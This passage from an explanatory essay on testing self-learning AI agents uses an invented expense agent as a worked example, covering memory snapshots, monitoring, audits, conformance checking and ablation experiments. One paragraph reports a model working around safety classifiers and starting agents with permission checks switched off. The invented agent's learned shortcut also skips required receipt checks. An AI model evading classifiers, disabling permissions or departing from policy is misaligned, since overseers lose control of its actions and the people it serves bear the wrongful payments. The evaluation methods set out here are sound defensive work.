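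The results of testing a snapshot can depend on when it was taken. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares agents with and without memory as they work through the same emails in the same order. The agents with memory committed more safety violations. Because later emails differ from earlier ones, a running total of violations doesn't show whether memory becomes more dangerous as it grows. The study therefore also runs a fixed set of tests on copies of the memory saved at different points. The expense company could do the same with its agent's libraries from March, April, May and June. If wrongful payments jumped between April and May, it would only need to look at files that had changed in between.

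The evaluator also has to keep the snapshot fixed during the test. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), simulated doctor agents worked through 500 patient records, and by the third pass with memory their strict accuracy had risen from 9.2 to 34.2 percent. Because the records were the same each time, the agents may partly have been remembering answers, so the study also used 200 new records. However, the agent with memory kept adding to its memory during that comparison. This is a fair way to measure an agent that learns as it goes, but in a safety test it would mean that the agent changed between the first case and the last.

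Monitoring finds behaviour that is too rare for most tests to catch. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, starting other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. At a rate of 0.01 percent, a test would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such case.

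OpenAI has gone further with GPT-6 Astra by monitoring the model's full sessions within the company, including its reasoning, and requiring it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. OpenAI also monitors all outside use of Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power, although it finds Astra harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning is poorly suited to skills that contain programs. For example, SEABench's monitor missed almost half the harm that followed changes to skills and tools. It would be safer to examine the expense agent's payments as well.

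### Audits of ordinary flights

Monitoring usually targets signs of trouble, so it can miss habits that seem to work. Airlines had a similar problem. Pilots tend to follow procedures closely when they know an examiner is watching, and accident reports cover only the few flights that went badly. In the 1990s, psychologist Robert Helmreich's group at the University of Texas worked with airlines to develop the Line Operations Safety Audit.

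In such an audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The observer records difficulties, such as bad weather or a confusing instruction from air traffic control, as well as the crew's errors and how the crew handles both. The airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees, and the records leave out the crew's names. In early audits, deliberate departures from procedure were the most common kind of error, but few put the aircraft in danger.

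The number of departures is therefore a poor measure of danger. The helicopter crews in northern Iraq had departed from their orders safely for years. An audit is more useful if it also records what made each departure safe, because that condition may later fail.

The expense company could have someone from finance draw 50 claims at random each month and use the agent's log to reconstruct how it handled each one. The reviewer would note anything unusual, any departure from the policy, and who or what would have caught a mistake. That last note might be the first sign that the finance office had stopped checking small payments. Since these are real claims the agent has already handled, the reviewer doesn't need to worry that the agent recognized a test.

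Software can compare every logged claim with the policy, whereas a person can read only a sample. Process mining, a field that the computer scientist Wil van der Aalst did much to establish, uses the event records kept by business software to reconstruct how work is done. One of its techniques, conformance checking, matches recorded steps to prescribed ones and counts those that are missing or extra.

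Suppose the policy prescribes five steps: open the claim, look up the card statement, request a receipt, check it, and approve. The log shows that the agent opened the claim, looked up the statement and approved. Two steps are missing. A common way of scoring this is to divide the mismatches by the number there would be if nothing matched, here the three recorded steps plus the five prescribed ones:

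1 − 2/8 = 0.75

The two missing steps made up the entire receipt check, so a score of 75 percent makes the result look better than it was. If the company weights each of those steps ten times as heavily as the others, the score falls to 1 − 20/26, or 23 percent. The weights are a judgement about risk, and software can't supply them. Software also can't check the rule that doubtful claims go to the finance office until someone defines "doubtful" in terms of what the log records.

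The company could score how closely the same log matches the expense agent's shortcut, treating opening the claim as an implied first step. The match would be perfect, but only an experiment can show whether the shortcut caused the agent's behaviour.

### An evaluation of the expense agent

In this invented evaluation, the company copies the agent at the end of June, including its model version, stated instructions, tools, remembered facts and library of 40 skills. It switches off the review step and connects the copy to a duplicate of the claims portal that records payments without sending money. The duplicate portal has to respond realistically. OpenAI found that its simulated tools became convincing only after the model imitating them could consult real files and records of past tool responses.

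The company assembles 100 suspicious claims, 100 ordinary ones and 100 related tasks, such as processing supplier invoices. None comes from the records the agent learned from. A finance clerk writes down the acceptable ways to handle each case before anyone runs the agent. The ordinary claims are needed because an agent that sent every claim to the finance office would look perfectly safe on the suspicious ones. The related tasks test whether laxness about meals has spread to other work.

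The agent handles all 300 cases with its full library, with an empty library, and with irrelevant text of the same length under the same heading. For the suspicious claims, the first two conditions give these results:

| | Empty library, handled correctly | Empty library, wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|
| **Full library, handled correctly** | 51 | 3 |
| **Full library, wrongly paid** | 41 | 5 |

The agent wrongly pays 46 claims with its library and 8 without it. McNemar's test, which *MedEvoEval* also uses, ignores the 56 claims that had the same outcome with and without the library. Chance would split the other 44 as unevenly as 41 to 3 far less than once in a million times. If the agent also wrongly pays about 8 claims with the irrelevant text, the skills' content, rather than their length, is responsible.

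To find out which skills matter, the company could delete skills and rerun the agent on the suspicious claims. Testing each of the 40 skills separately would take 4,000 runs, but the logs show that the agent opened only five of them on these claims. Deleting those five one at a time takes 500 runs. Deleting the other 35 together takes 100 more, in case their one-line descriptions influenced the agent.

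Deleting the shortcut reduces wrongful payments from 46 to 31. Deleting only a similar skill for the sales team reduces them from 46 to 44, which could easily be chance, so that skill seems harmless when judged separately. Deleting both reduces them to 10, because when only one is deleted, the other still causes some of the same wrongful payments. It therefore makes sense to test deleting both skills whenever two cover the same kind of case.

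The conflict probes use 50 further claims for €120 without itemised receipts. The company writes two versions of the policy and two of the skill, all equally specific, and tests all four combinations. The figures are the percentage of claims the agent approves without asking for a receipt.

| | Skill says approve | Skill says ask for a receipt |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy says approve** | 98% | 40% |
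| **Policy says ask for a receipt** | 70% | 4% |

When the skill and the policy disagree, the agent follows the skill in 70 percent of cases if the skill is lax and in 60 percent if it is strict. If the company had tested only the lax skill, it couldn't have told whether the agent favours skills or favours approving claims. Averaged over the table, changing the skill moves the approval rate by 62 percentage points, and changing the policy moves it by 32. For this model and this decision, the agent usually follows the skill when the two conflict, but the policy has a substantial effect. Rewriting the policy might help, but probably not enough.

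The evaluation takes 1,800 runs, of which 900 are for the paired comparison, 700 for the removals and 200 for the conflict probes. At an assumed 50 cents a run, that costs €900. The clerk's time may well cost more, but the company can reuse the 300 cases after the model changes or the library changes substantially.

Deleting the two skills may not be enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that an evaluator can't tell from a good score straight after a fix whether the cause was repaired or only the harmful event was stopped. To find out, the evaluator has to let the agent start learning again and see whether the same influence returns. The company can do this by switching the copy's review step back on, giving the copy a few weeks of ordinary claims, and then rerunning the 100 suspicious ones. If the copy has written a new shortcut by then, the company needs to change the review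 step, or it will have to delete the same skill every few months.
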